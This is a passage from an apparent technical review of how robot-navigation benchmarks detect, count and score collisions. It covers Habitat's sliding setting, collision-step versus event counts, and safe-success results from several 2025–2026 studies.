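The organisers of the annual Habitat challenge acted on the study quickly. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), the competition's official page, lists the removal of sliding among several changes meant to make the point-goal task more realistic. The organisers also removed the sensor that gave agents their exact position and heading, added noise to the motors and cameras, and widened the agents' bodies to match the LoCoBot. The wider body alone made many of the 2019 episodes impossible to complete.

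In 2020, the winning point-goal entry succeeded in only 28% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.21. These low scores can't be attributed to blocking, because so much else had changed at the same time. For example, an agent that has to estimate its position from noisy camera images can easily stop in the wrong place without touching anything.

The organisers of the challenge added a motor noise model from the same source that Kadian and colleagues had used, although the search in that study, which informed the challenge, had found that simulation predicted the robot's performance best without noise. They may have wanted agents to cope with noise, which is a reasonable aim for a competition but differs from predicting which agent will do best.

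The object-goal task also switched to blocking but kept its exact position sensor. Both the official page and the paper by Batra and colleagues repeat that agents which exploit sliding fail disastrously on real robots. Neither gives the scores by type of training, which would have shown that three agents trained with sliding had averaged 0.61.

The challenge turned off sliding in its own settings, but Habitat still allowed it by default. Outside the competition, agents could still slide unless researchers turned the setting off themselves.

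### A success that depended on the default

Five years later, the default affected a debate about how agents should learn to see. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) studied a task in which an agent must find the spot where a given photograph was taken. The agent has to compare the photograph with its camera view and work out which way to go.

Two recent systems, DEBiT and FGPrompt, had similar reported success rates (94% and 92%) despite very different networks and training. DEBiT's developers first train a large visual network to estimate the relative position of two views of a scene. FGPrompt has a much smaller network, which takes the photograph and the current view stacked together as one image and learns only by trial and error on the navigation task. If a small network could do so well without any preparatory training, the extra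 effort behind DEBiT would be hard to justify.

Monaci and colleagues trained both designs under the same conditions, along with several variants, and did so once with sliding on and once with it off. Each agent here was tested in the setting in which it had trained:

| Design | Success rate, sliding on | Success rate, sliding off | SPL, sliding on | SPL, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEBiT, with preparatory training | 90.5% | 81.7% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
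| Stacked images, as in FGPrompt | 83.6% | 31.7% | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Stacked images, simpler network | 83.2% | 44.6% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Images processed separately | 13.8% | 12.8% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

FGPrompt's design was 7 percentage points behind DEBiT with sliding on and 50 points behind with it off. A researcher who saw only the scores with sliding on could reasonably have concluded that the preparatory training was hardly worthwhile. The setting also changed the order of the two stacked designs. Their success rates were almost equal with sliding on, but the simpler network was 13 points ahead with it off.

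Monaci and colleagues concluded that the recent success of small networks trained only by trial and error was mostly due to sliding. Their follow-up experiments support this, but also show that such networks had learned something useful. The FGPrompt-style agent trained with sliding on succeeded in 54.6% of episodes when tested with sliding off. That is 29 points lower than its score with sliding on, but 23 points higher than the score of the same design trained with sliding off from the start. After some further training with sliding off, it reached 65.7%.

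This result is surprising because we would expect an agent to do best in the conditions it trained in. Monaci and colleagues propose that an agent trained with blocking keeps getting stuck early in training. It seldom reaches the last few metres of a route, so it rarely sees the goal from nearby and gets little practice at matching the photograph to the view. Sliding gets an unskilled agent past obstacles, which gives it that practice.

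They tested the idea by freezing each agent's visual network and training a small add-on to estimate the position of one view relative to another. For the FGPrompt-style agents, the estimate was within 1 m and 10 degrees in 18.4% of cases with the network trained with sliding and 12.5% with the one trained with blocking. Both results are poor, but the difference is in the direction the explanation predicts.

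DEBiT behaved differently. Its visual network was already trained and stayed fixed, so DEBiT had less to learn from sliding. When tested with blocking, the version trained with sliding scored 59.5%, compared with 81.7% for the version trained with blocking. Extra training raised the lower score only to 79.6%.

This might also explain why the colour agent did unexpectedly well on the LoCoBot. Working out distances from colour images is harder than reading them from a depth camera, so that agent had the most to gain from extra practice. But the task and the training noise were different, and the colour agent showed no such advantage in the blocked Gibson tests. Monaci and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, so their study doesn't show what happens on a real robot.

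The habit of sliding did cause some failures. When the FGPrompt-style agent trained with sliding failed in the blocked test, it usually got stuck against something and ran out of time far from the goal. The further training with sliding off reduced these failures. Allowing sliding early in training and removing it later may therefore be sensible, provided that the final test uses blocking.

### Who still leaves sliding on?

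Monaci and colleagues also checked the published code of six navigation systems. Five turned sliding off in their configuration files, and FGPrompt left it at the default. The settings were hard to confirm because Habitat assembles them from several files, and a later file can override an earlier one. FGPrompt's code contained a file that turned sliding off, but nothing appeared to use it. Monaci and colleagues ran the program to make sure and found sliding on in both training and testing.

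They describe a consensus among researchers that sliding should be off. Six systems are a small sample, however, and the consensus does not extend to instruction following, where sliding is the standard setting according to Pham and colleagues, who tested six agents on R2R-CE. Turning sliding off lowered those agents' success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Yet of the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed with results on the usual continuous benchmarks, only three stated whether sliding was on.

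## What counts as a collision or a disturbance?

The sliding setting determines what happens after a robot touches something. A benchmark also needs a way to detect the touch, and the choice of detector can change the results just as much.

A collision is unintended contact between the robot and its surroundings. A disturbance is an unintended change to objects that the task did not ask the robot to move. A robot can collide with a wall without disturbing anything, and it can disturb a wine glass without touching it by pushing a box into it.

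Benchmarks use five main kinds of detector:

| What the detector checks | What it registers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation mesh | A forward step cut short at the edge of the mesh | Moving people, objects left off the mesh, arms that reach beyond the simulated body |
| Failure to move | A forward step that leaves the robot where it was | Contact that lets the robot slide onwards |
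| Rigid-body contact | Two simulated bodies touching | How hard they touched, and what happened next |
| Contact force | How hard two bodies pressed on each other | Whether anything moved or broke |
| Object displacement | How far an object moved | Contact with anything that stayed in place |

### Two tests for the same step

When an agent in Habitat tries to step forward, the simulator checks whether the navigation mesh allows the full distance. Pham and colleagues count contact with the simulator's own flag, which is 1 if the step came out shorter than commanded and 0 otherwise:

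$$\kappa_t = \mathbf{1}\left[\,\|p'_t - p_t\|^2 + 10^{-5} < \|p^{\star}_t - p_t\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the agent's position before the step, $p^{\star}_t$ is the position it was trying to reach, and $p'_t$ is the position the simulator allowed. $\mathbf{1}[\ ]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true. The small constant allows for rounding. The flag comes on if a 25 cm step is shortened by more than about 0.02 mm, so even a slight graze counts.

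Some navigation code has no access to this flag and infers contact from a failure to move. Pham and colleagues reproduced that test, which they call the displacement proxy:

$$\hat{\kappa}_t = \mathbf{1}\left[\,a_t = \text{forward} \ \text{ and } \ \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| < 10^{-4}\ \text{m}\,\right]$$

The proxy is 1 only if the action $a_t$ was a forward step and the agent moved less than 0.1 mm. Despite its name, it measures the agent's movement, not any object's.

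Under blocking, the two tests should mostly agree, because a blocked agent stays at or near its starting point. Under sliding, they give very different results, because an agent that slides along a wall is still moving, so the flag registers contact and the proxy doesn't. The proxy would register a flat wall only if the agent hit it within about 0.02 degrees of head-on, though it could also register contact if the agent got wedged in a corner.

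In the sliding runs on R2R-CE, the proxy classed as clean 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes in which the flag had registered contact, depending on the agent. ETP-R1, an agent that plans its route on a network of connected places, succeeded in about 1,190 of 1,839 episodes. The flag marks about 495 of those successes (41.7%) as unsafe, while the proxy marks about 76 of them (6.4%).

The proxy is better suited to finding agents that are stuck. Pham and colleagues use it that way, counting an agent as stuck after it tries to move forward five times in a row without moving.

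The flag can be wrong too. It responds to the edge of the mesh, and some edges have no visible surface behind them, so it may register a collision where a real robot would touch nothing. It can also miss real collisions, because only forward steps can set it. If a robot swung a tray into a shelf while turning, the flag would not record it. The agent's cylindrical body is a reasonable stand-in for a small wheeled robot, but not for a humanoid whose elbows stick out.

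### Touching, pressing and moving

Physics engines keep a list of which simulated objects are touching. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, uses this list to detect contact. Its main rule is that forbidden contact must never be sustained, and a second rule checks that any sustained contact eventually ends. Because the benchmark sets no minimum force or depth of contact, it could count a light, lasting touch as a violation but not a short, hard knock.

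Force readings distinguish a knock from a touch, but benchmarks summarise them differently. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) limits the peak force at any one step, whereas an older household benchmark, ManiSkill-HAB, limits the total force over the run. Suppose one robot leans on a cupboard with a force of 5 newtons for 100 steps, and another hits it once with 200 newtons. The first robot has the higher total (500 against 200), but the second has the higher peak (200 against 5). The two quantities are not directly comparable, so *SafeVLA-Bench* does not use ManiSkill-HAB's limits.

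Measurements of contact and force don't show what happened to the object afterwards. *SafeStage* (2026), which tests robot arms working near objects they should leave alone, checks whether an obstacle moved, tilted or fell as well as whether anything touched it. It also counts contact by the object the robot is carrying, such as a saucepan that hits a vase even though the arm stays clear of it.

Disturbances can also pass from one object to another. The video-labelling instructions in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) count it as a violation if the robot pushes another object into the one it was told to avoid. A violation in any frame makes the whole clip a failure, even if the robot later backs away. A detector that checked only for contact between the robot and the protected object would miss an indirect push. Comparing the protected object's position at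 the start and end would catch the push if the object stayed displaced, but would miss a bottle that wobbled and settled back in place.

### Why scanned buildings can't show disturbance

Nothing in the scanned buildings used by Pham and colleagues can move. Walls and floor lamps are both fixed parts of the mesh. If the simulated agent walks into a lamp, the agent stops or slides past, and the lamp stays upright. A score that measured how far objects were displaced would be 0 in every episode, however often the agent hit them.

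Fixed furniture can also make contact seem more obstructive than it would be in a real home. Turning sliding off makes walls more realistic, but a light plastic chair then stops an agent as firmly as a brick wall. The agent may run out of time and fail, whereas a real robot might push the chair across the room and succeed.

Measuring disturbance requires objects that can move separately and a record of where they started. The interactive navigation tests that Yokoyama and colleagues used have both, so they can score how much the robot displaced. The score covers only objects the simulator allows to move. In a scene with movable boxes and a fixed bookcase, the tests can detect that a robot scattered the boxes, but not that it would have pulled the bookcase over.

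### One long press or six brief touches

A benchmark also needs a rule for counting the contacts its detector registers. Pham and colleagues call each step when the detector registers contact a collision step, and each unbroken run of such steps a collision event.

Suppose two robots each take 100 steps to reach a goal. Robot A drives into a wall, pushes against it for 40 steps in a row, and touches nothing else. Robot B clips six door frames, touching each for one step.

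| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision steps | 40 | 6 |
| Collision events | 1 | 6 |
| Share of steps with a collision | 40% | 6% |
| Events per 100 steps | 1 | 6 |
| Any contact in the episode? | Yes | Yes |

Robot A looks worse if we count steps, but Robot B looks worse if we count events. The share of episodes with any contact can't distinguish them. "Collisions per episode" could mean the average of either count, so the phrase needs a definition. It is also hard to say which robot is worse, because Robot A may have put more strain on its motors, while Robot B had six chances to damage something.

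Pham and colleagues' results show the same reversal. Under blocking, the older agent CMA averaged 299.8 collision steps and 3.63 events per episode. StreamVLN, a newer model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, averaged 201.5 steps and 46.78 events. CMA mostly got stuck and kept pushing, at about 83 steps per event, while StreamVLN had many short contacts of about 4 steps each.

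Some of those short contacts may be repeated attempts at the same obstacle. Turns never set the flag, so an agent that pushes against a sofa, turns a little and pushes again produces two events with one obstacle.

The choice between counting collision steps and counting events also affects how we judge attempts to make agents safer. The collision guard, a program that blocks risky forward steps, cut CMA's average to 6.3 collision steps, but events rose to 5.78. Events also rose for two of the other four agents on R2R-CE. Pham and colleagues explain that the guard breaks one long contact into several short ones. When they merged events that fell within 12 actions of each other, the guarded agents had between 0.95 and 2.81 events per episode, below their unguarded counts. A fair comparison would merge the unguarded events in the same way, which could lower those counts too. The guard is still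 clearly an improvement for CMA, but a paper that reported only events would have suggested that it made CMA worse. Pham and colleagues recommend reporting both collision steps and events.

### Three meanings of "collision rate"

Papers also divide these counts by different things. The safety survey by Li and colleagues defines collision rate as

$$CR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{T_i}$$

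Here $T_i$ is how many timesteps episode $i$ lasted, and $c_i$ is how many collision events it contained. This makes episodes of different lengths easier to compare, but it favours slow robots. A robot that hits two chairs in 100 steps has a rate of 0.02, which drops to 0.01 if it takes 200 steps to hit the same two chairs. Pham and colleagues also report a rate per step, but they count collision steps instead of events.

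Elsewhere, collision rate means the share of episodes with at least one collision. *TANGO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this definition for a humanoid robot that follows directions in everyday language through cluttered rooms, stepping over some obstacles and ducking under others. In simulation, the TANGO system collided in 9.90% of episodes, compared with 17.49% for a system that paired a navigation model with the robot maker's walking controller.

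They then tested both systems on a real humanoid, but reported the average number of collisions per trial, which the paper notes is a different measure from the one used in simulation. In the cluttered setting, their system averaged 0.73 collisions and the rival 1.93, over 15 trials each.

The figure 0.73 is the average number of collisions per trial, from 11 collisions in 15 trials. The share of trials with a collision could be anywhere from 7%, if all 11 happened in one trial, to 73%, if each happened in a different trial. We therefore can't tell whether the real robot collided in a larger share of runs than the simulated one. The new system did better than its rival on both measures, and that comparison is easier to trust, though 15 trials is a small number.

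The formula for the real trials adds up the recorded collisions but doesn't define when one ends and the next begins. An observer who sees the robot's arm scrape along a shelf could record one collision or several.

### Contact the task requires

In most navigation tasks, a robot doesn't need to touch anything but the floor, but manipulation requires contact, so a manipulation benchmark has to specify which contacts are allowed.

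*Don't Run with Scissors* (2025), which studies robot-control models with parts of their networks removed, counts unintended contact by any part of the arm except the end effector (the gripper or tool at the tip). This avoids penalising the robot for grasping things, but it also leaves out unintended contact by the gripper, the part most likely to knock over a nearby glass.

*SafeManip* instead lists the allowed contacts. The robot may touch the object it is handling and the fixture it has to use, such as a door handle. The object may touch the surface it was resting on and its destination. Any other contact by the arm or the held object is forbidden. The rule exempts the robot's base, so a mobile robot could roll into a cabinet without violating the rule.

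Which events should count depends on the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* switches off its tilt rule when the robot slides a bottle into a wine rack, because the bottle must tilt to go in. For tasks such as opening a drawer, it also switches off the rule against moving bystander objects. That prevents false alarms, but it also means the rule can't flag a robot that knocks a cup off the cabinet while pulling the drawer.

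*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) criticises collision rates for counting harmless contact, such as touching the table while picking up a cup or nudging one object aside to reach another. It proposes judging the consequences for the objects instead. This treats harmless nudges sensibly, but the proposed score covers only objects within the scope of the task, so a vase outside that scope could fall without affecting the score.

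The same distinction applies to robots that work with people. A care robot may have to hold someone's arm, so a rule against all contact would make its job impossible. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that any safety claim state which kinds of contact are permitted, for which users and in what setting.

### Why a count says nothing about severity

The survey by Li and colleagues warns that collision rate treats light and hard impacts alike, and the same is true of all these counts. A rate of one collision per run could describe a robot that scuffs a skirting board each time or one that breaks a window. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot can finish a manipulation task despite unstable grasps, excessive force or near misses. A near miss involves no contact, so even a perfect collision detector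 would not record it.

Measuring severity is harder than it sounds, because physical measures can disagree. Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025), in *CostNav*, simulated a delivery robot on city pavements and recorded two quantities for its collisions. Impulse is force added up over time, and the other quantity is the change in speed. Two of the seven navigation methods they tested came out in opposite orders:

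| Method | Average collision impulse | Average change in speed | Estimated injury cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 580 N·s | 0.27 m/s | $9.76 |
| ViNT | 176 N·s | 0.85 m/s | $29.89 |

NoMaD had over three times ViNT's impulse, but ViNT had over three times NoMaD's change in speed. This may be because NoMaD moved very slowly and timed out in 78% of its runs. A slow robot that pushes against an obstacle for long can build up a large impulse without a sudden jolt. Kim, Seong and colleagues based injury costs on the change in speed, so ViNT came out as more dangerous to pedestrians. Those costs are rough because they come from vehicle crash data adjusted for the robot's lower weight.

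One paper measures property damage by counting contacts with bollards, mailboxes, bins and glass, then multiplying each count by a repair or replacement price. This accounts for differences in price between objects but not for the severity of each contact, so a tap on the glass counts as much as a crash through it.

Even an accurate force reading would not be enough to determine how much a collision harms a person. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* explains that injury depends on the robot's mechanics, how its controller reacts during contact, and which body tissue it presses on. A push that is harmless against a padded shoulder could injure an eye.

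## How many successful navigation runs contain collisions?

Pham and colleagues tested six instruction-following agents in simulation and found that between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs contained at least one collision. In two other benchmarks from 2026, the unsafe share of successful runs ranged from under 1% to over 99%. The range is wide because the benchmarks differ in which agents they test, how crowded the surroundings are, and what they count as unsafe.

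### Six agents on the same routes

Pham and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,839 episodes of R2R-CE, set in scanned buildings that the agents never saw in training. They kept the agents' networks unchanged but standardised how the agents moved. For example, OmniNav's original code jumps the agent straight to the next point it has chosen, but here the agent had to get there in ordinary steps. They also switched off a routine that lets ETPNav retry a blocked step in other directions. The results may therefore differ from those the agents' developers reported.

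Under sliding, the usual setting for this task, the agent with the highest success rate also had the highest unsafe share of successes:

| Agent | Success rate | Unsafe share of successes | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% |
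| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes without a collision. For OmniNav, 67.5% × 0.432 gives 29.2%, which moves it from first place to fourth. OmniNav reached the goal in about 53 more episodes than ETP-R1, but did so without a collision in about 157 fewer. StreamVLN and ETPNav also swap places, but they differ by only seven or eight episodes, which could easily be chance. OmniNav trails both by about 5 points, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

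The newer agents reach the goal much more often than Seq2Seq and CMA, the two from 2020. ETP-R1 succeeds almost three times as often as Seq2Seq, but nearly the same share of its successful runs are unsafe. Its safe success rate is higher because it reaches the goal more often.

Most of these collisions happened before the final approach to the goal. In unsafe successes, the median first collision came 32–46% of the way through the episode, depending on the agent. ETP-R1's unsafe successes contained five collision steps on average, with a median of three.

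ETP-R1 and ETPNav also ran 1,223 episodes of RxR-CE, a similar benchmark with longer routes. ETP-R1 succeeded almost as often as on R2R-CE (64.4% against 64.6%), but 79.1% of its successes were unsafe, so its safe success rate fell from 37.7% to 13.5%. ETPNav's unsafe share was 78.3%. The extra chances to hit something on a longer route can't fully explain the increase, because collisions also took up a larger share of each agent's steps (10%, compared with 4–5% on R2R-CE). The two benchmarks also use different camera positions, turning angles and body sizes.

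Pham and colleagues caution that their measure detects contact with the edge of the navigation mesh, not physical harm, so some of these unsafe successes may involve only a graze. But the buildings contain no people, pets or movable objects, so the agents had fewer things to hit than they would in a home.

### Under blocking, fewer successes are unsafe but collisions rise

All six agents did worse when Pham and colleagues repeated the episodes under blocking:

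| Agent | Success rate | Change from sliding | Unsafe share of successes | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% | −14.1 points | 42.3% | 29.1% |
| ETPNav | 41.5% | −15.4 points | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| OmniNav | 31.4% | −36.1 points | 48.4% | 16.2% |
| StreamVLN | 27.7% | −28.3 points | 17.6% | 22.8% |
| CMA | 12.1% | −18.1 points | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 10.4% | −11.7 points | 20.9% | 8.2% |

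The unsafe share fell for every agent except ETP-R1, even though the average share of steps with a collision rose from 4–8% under sliding to 14–62% under blocking. Many runs with contact now got stuck and failed, so they no longer counted as successes. StreamVLN's unsafe share fell from 38.5% to 17.6%, which on its own looks like an improvement, but its safe success rate also fell, from 34.4% to 22.8%.

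Few papers state which setting they used, which is a serious problem when the changes are this large. ETP-R1 beats StreamVLN under both settings, but StreamVLN would appear to be ahead if one paper reported ETP-R1 under blocking (50.5%) and another reported StreamVLN under sliding (56.0%). None of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed reported safety separately for successful and failed runs.

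### A collision guard as a test of SPL

Pham and colleagues built a collision guard that reduces contact without changing the agent's network, which allows a direct test of the scores. The guard makes two checks before each forward step. The first rejects the step if the agent has already tried to move forward from the same place in the same direction and failed to move. The second uses depth cameras to reject a step that would bring the agent within 5 cm of an obstacle. After rejecting a step, the guard finds the smallest turn that leads to a clear path, moves the agent one step that way and returns control.

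They ran four of the agents with and without the guard under sliding:

| Agent | Success rate | SPL (out of 100) | Safe success rate | Collision steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% → 63.8% | 55.5 → 55.2 | 37.7% → 50.1% | 3.9 → 1.4 |
| ETPNav | 56.9% → 56.3% | 49.1 → 48.9 | 34.0% → 45.4% | 4.5 → 1.9 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% → 56.7% | 49.4 → 49.8 | 34.4% → 42.5% | 26.0 → 9.4 |
| CMA | 30.2% → 29.6% | 28.3 → 27.2 | 17.8% → 21.9% | 27.2 → 3.2 |

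With the guard, ETP-R1 completed about 228 more episodes without a collision, and its SPL fell by 0.3. All four gains in safe success are clearly different from zero, but none of the changes in success rate or SPL is. On a leaderboard based on SPL, the two versions of ETP-R1 would tie, or the version with more collisions would rank slightly higher.

This is evidence that SPL does not penalize collisions, but not that it rewarded them here. The average path ratio of ETP-R1's successful runs (SPL divided by success rate) was 0.86 without the guard and 0.87 with it. Avoiding collisions did not make the routes noticeably longer, probably because the guard mostly turns the agent slightly, which adds no distance. SPL therefore gives agents little incentive to cut corners on these routes, at least if they were not trained to exploit it.

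Under blocking, the guard also raised success rates, from 31.4% to 60.7% for OmniNav, 12.1% to 24.7% for CMA and 50.5% to 57.4% for ETP-R1. An unguarded agent that walks into a sofa often repeats the same step, perhaps because its view has hardly changed, until it runs out of steps or decisions. The guard moves it to a new position, where it can choose a different route. For four of the five agents in this test, at least 93% of the net gain in success came from episodes where the unguarded agent had got stuck. For StreamVLN the figure was 79%, and its share of episodes that ran out of time fell from 52.9% to 1.1%.

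We might therefore expect success rate and SPL to be reasonable guides to safety under blocking. Pham and colleagues' tests of the guard's parts show that they are not. They ran ETP-R1 under blocking with each check on its own:

| Version of ETP-R1 | Success rate | SPL (out of 100) | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50.5% | 43.3 | 29.1% |
| Memory of failed steps only | 57.6% | 49.5 | 29.1% |
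| Depth check only | 52.9% | 45.5 | 39.2% |
| Both checks | 57.4% | 49.7 | 39.2% |

The memory check frees the agent after it has hit something, so it raises the success rate but not the number of safe runs. The depth check prevents the first collision. Removing the depth check barely changes success rate or SPL but lowers the safe success rate by 10 points, so a developer who looked only at the first two scores could drop it as useless.

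Pham and colleagues also tried a guard that took the location of every obstacle directly from the navigation mesh. With it, ETP-R1 succeeded in 62.6% of all episodes, and in 61.3% of all episodes it succeeded without a collision. These routes can therefore be completed without contact, and most of the remaining problem is detecting obstacles in time. No real robot has such perfect information, and Pham and colleagues have not tested their guard on one.

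### Ending the run at the first collision

*RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach to indoor navigation. Any collision ends the episode as a failure, so every success is free of collisions. The benchmark runs in Habitat with scans of real buildings, 800 for training and 50 for the final test. The agent has a colour camera and no map. It must reach a point 4–8 m away, then it gets a new goal from where it stands, up to 32 in a row. The collision test is similar to the one Pham and colleagues used.

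Lee and colleagues trained the agents themselves, some by imitating recorded routes and others by trial and error. The results on 1,000 test episodes varied widely:

| Agent | Reached the first goal | Goals reached, out of 32 | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT (imitation) | 9.3% | 0.1 | 465.4 |
| NoMaD (imitation) | 75.1% | 4.5 | 31.0 |
| PPO (trial and error) | 81.9% | 8.7 | 15.5 |
| DD-PPO (trial and error) | 88.6% | 13.9 | 8.7 |

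DD-PPO's 88.6% is less reassuring for a robot in use, which would have to make many trips in a row. On average, DD-PPO reached fewer than half of its 32 goals before a collision or the time limit ended the episode, and it collided once every 115 m. A version that also estimated depth from the camera images averaged 20.8 goals and collided about once every 280 m.

DD-PPO had earlier achieved nearly perfect success and SPL in tests that ignored collisions, and Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter task. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not run the same agents with the collision rule switched off. The earlier tests also took place in different buildings, which may account for part of the difference.

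In training, the agent gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost only 0.1 for a collision. But a collision also ended the episode, so the agent lost the chance to earn points from the remaining goals. This may be why an agent trained with an additional limit on collisions did only slightly better in the test than ordinary PPO, with 9.0 goals instead of 8.7 and 13.7 collisions per kilometre instead of 15.5.

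Lee and colleagues also ran NoMaD on a small wheeled robot in offices and a house. The version trained only on simulated routes reached its first goal in 60% of 20 episodes, compared with 75.1% in the simulated test. Collisions rose sixfold, from 31 per kilometre in simulation to 196, or about one every 5 m. They describe the transfer as promising because the same network reached its first goal in only 30% of episodes when trained on existing real-world recordings. Twenty episodes are too few for precise rates, but such a large increase in collisions is hard to dismiss.

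### An obstacle on every route

A robot in a home may find a child or a vase directly in its way. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated this in kitchens in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*. They combined five room layouts, seven routes and 18 obstacles, ranging from a baby and a dog to a table lamp and a cardboard box. After excluding one nonsensical combination per layout, they had 625 tasks, and each robot controller attempted each task three times. A task succeeds if the robot ends within 0.5 m of the goal, facing roughly the right way. It is a safe success if the robot also never touches the obstacle.

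They tested three ways of using AI models to control the robot. Some models turned camera images and instructions directly into movements. With PIVOT, a model picked the next point from numbered candidates on an overhead image. With VoxPoser, a model wrote a short program that set how far the robot should stay from each obstacle, and a conventional search algorithm then planned the path.

| Control method | Models tested | Success rate | Safe success rate | Unsafe share of successes |
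|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 4 | 28.1–69.2% | 11.4–39.2% | 42.2–59.4% |
| PIVOT | 8 | 47.8–96.2% | 38.7–86.0% | 10.5–22.2% |
| VoxPoser | 8 | 52.5–99.7% | 50.5–98.0% | 0.5–5.1% |

The VoxPoser results show that a high success rate can occur with very few unsafe successes. But VoxPoser's task was easier than that of the directly controlled robots, which had only their own cameras. VoxPoser received an overhead image and a description of the objects in the scene, and its search algorithm could plan around an obstacle at a known position. Bae and colleagues therefore compare models only within each method.

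Counting only safe successes did not change the ranking of the four direct-control models. Among the VoxPoser models, it moved Qwen3.5-4B from sixth place to first, though the top models were within a few points of one another on both measures.

Telling one directly controlled model to be careful didn't improve its safe success rate. The rate was 38.7% when the instruction only named the destination, 37.9% with "while avoiding obstacles" added, and 34.7% when the instruction asked it to slow down and keep its distance. The safe success rate rose from 37.9% to 44.6% when the model proposed four possible movements at a time and a second model chose one based on simulated images of the outcomes. The overall success rate also rose slightly. These comparisons used one run per task instead of three, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

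Avoiding an obstacle, such as a baby, often requires a detour. VoxPoser's paths were on average 1.38 to 1.42 times as long as a reference path planned with the obstacle out of the way. Bae and colleagues do not report SPL, but if a benchmark calculated it with that reference, a successful run 1.4 times as long would score only 0.71 because of the detour.

A robot may avoid contact and still move carelessly. In runs that ended safely, the VoxPoser and PIVOT robots generally kept further from fragile objects than from sturdy ones. But the VoxPoser robot passed about 4–11 cm closer to people and pets than to fragile objects, and the PIVOT robot about 11–19 cm closer. Some of this may be due to size, since a person leaves less room to pass than a wine glass does. A run in which the robot passes a few centimetres from a child still counts as a full success in the safe success rate.

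### Streets that keep moving

In the benchmarks so far, only the robot moves. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts a simulated delivery robot on city pavements with pedestrians, vehicles, traffic lights and slippery patches. It uses eight general-purpose AI models that accept images and text. At each decision, the model receives the view from the robot and outputs an action, which is to move up to 4 m, turn or wait.

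They ran every model on the 36 hardest episodes, once with the simulator paused while the model was deciding and once with the street still moving. In the second condition, a model that took ten seconds to decide left the robot standing among pedestrians for ten seconds. A safe success required the robot to arrive without colliding, touching a hazard such as spilled oil, or breaking a traffic rule.

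| Measure | All eight models, paused | All eight models, real time | GPT-6 Astra, paused | GPT-6 Astra, real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 91.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% | 100% |
| SPL | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.926 | 0.984 |
| Safe success rate | 19.8% | 0.7% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Collisions per episode | 3.3 | 40.7 | 2.5 | 29.8 |

In real time, SPL rose for seven of the eight models, while collisions rose for all eight. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had nearly twelve times as many collisions and an almost perfect SPL. The SPL figures for all eight models are averages of the individual scores that Xu and colleagues report.

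Successful runs can contain collisions because the benchmark ends an episode when a vehicle hits the robot, but not when the robot bumps into a pedestrian. All 25 failures in the paused runs and all 17 in the real-time runs were vehicle collisions, so the success rate reflected only this kind of contact. About 84% of the real-time collisions happened while the robot stood still as the model was deciding, and standing still adds nothing to the path length. Astra's SPL rose mainly because it completed all 36 routes instead of 34.

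When the models were set to reason for longer, their average success rate rose from 94.1% to 94.8%, but collisions also rose, from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode, and no run was a safe success.

The 0.7% figure amounts to two episodes out of 288. Prolonged contact can count as several collisions, so the figure of 40.7 collisions can overstate the number of separate accidents. The pedestrians follow scripts, and real people would probably step around a stationary robot more often. In real-time mode, the robots also touched an average of 1.8 hazards per episode, so many runs would have been unsafe even without a collision. The comparison between the two modes isn't perfectly controlled, because the real-time instructions encouraged shorter movements in busy scenes.

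A separate experiment avoids the difference in instructions. Xu and colleagues trained a small model in two ways and tested both versions on the same 16 routes, twice each, with a fixed delay of 3 seconds per decision. One version learned by imitating a planner that could see the whole simulation. The other learned from rewards and penalties attached to recorded runs, including some of its own. Both succeeded in 87.5% of runs and had nearly the same SPL (0.865 and 0.870), but the imitation-trained version had 6.7 collisions per 100 m and the reward-trained version had 2.0.

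### Why the rates can't be pooled

Across the studies, runs can succeed without being safe, and success rate and SPL can stay almost the same when the number of collisions changes greatly. The results also suggest that agents can collide less without succeeding less often. The collision guard, the choice among four proposed movements and the reward-based training all reduced unsafe behaviour with little or no loss of success.

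The studies do not support a single figure for how many successful navigation runs contain collisions. Suppose a robot scrapes a wall, carries on and reaches its goal. Each benchmark would record the run differently:

| Benchmark | Recorded result |
|---|---|
| R2R-CE, as tested by Pham and colleagues | Success with a collision, if the robot doesn't get stuck |
| Indoor benchmark by Lee and colleagues | Failure at the moment of contact |
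| Kitchen benchmark by Bae and colleagues | Safe success, because only the placed obstacle counts |
| Street benchmark by Xu and colleagues | Success with a collision, after a time penalty |

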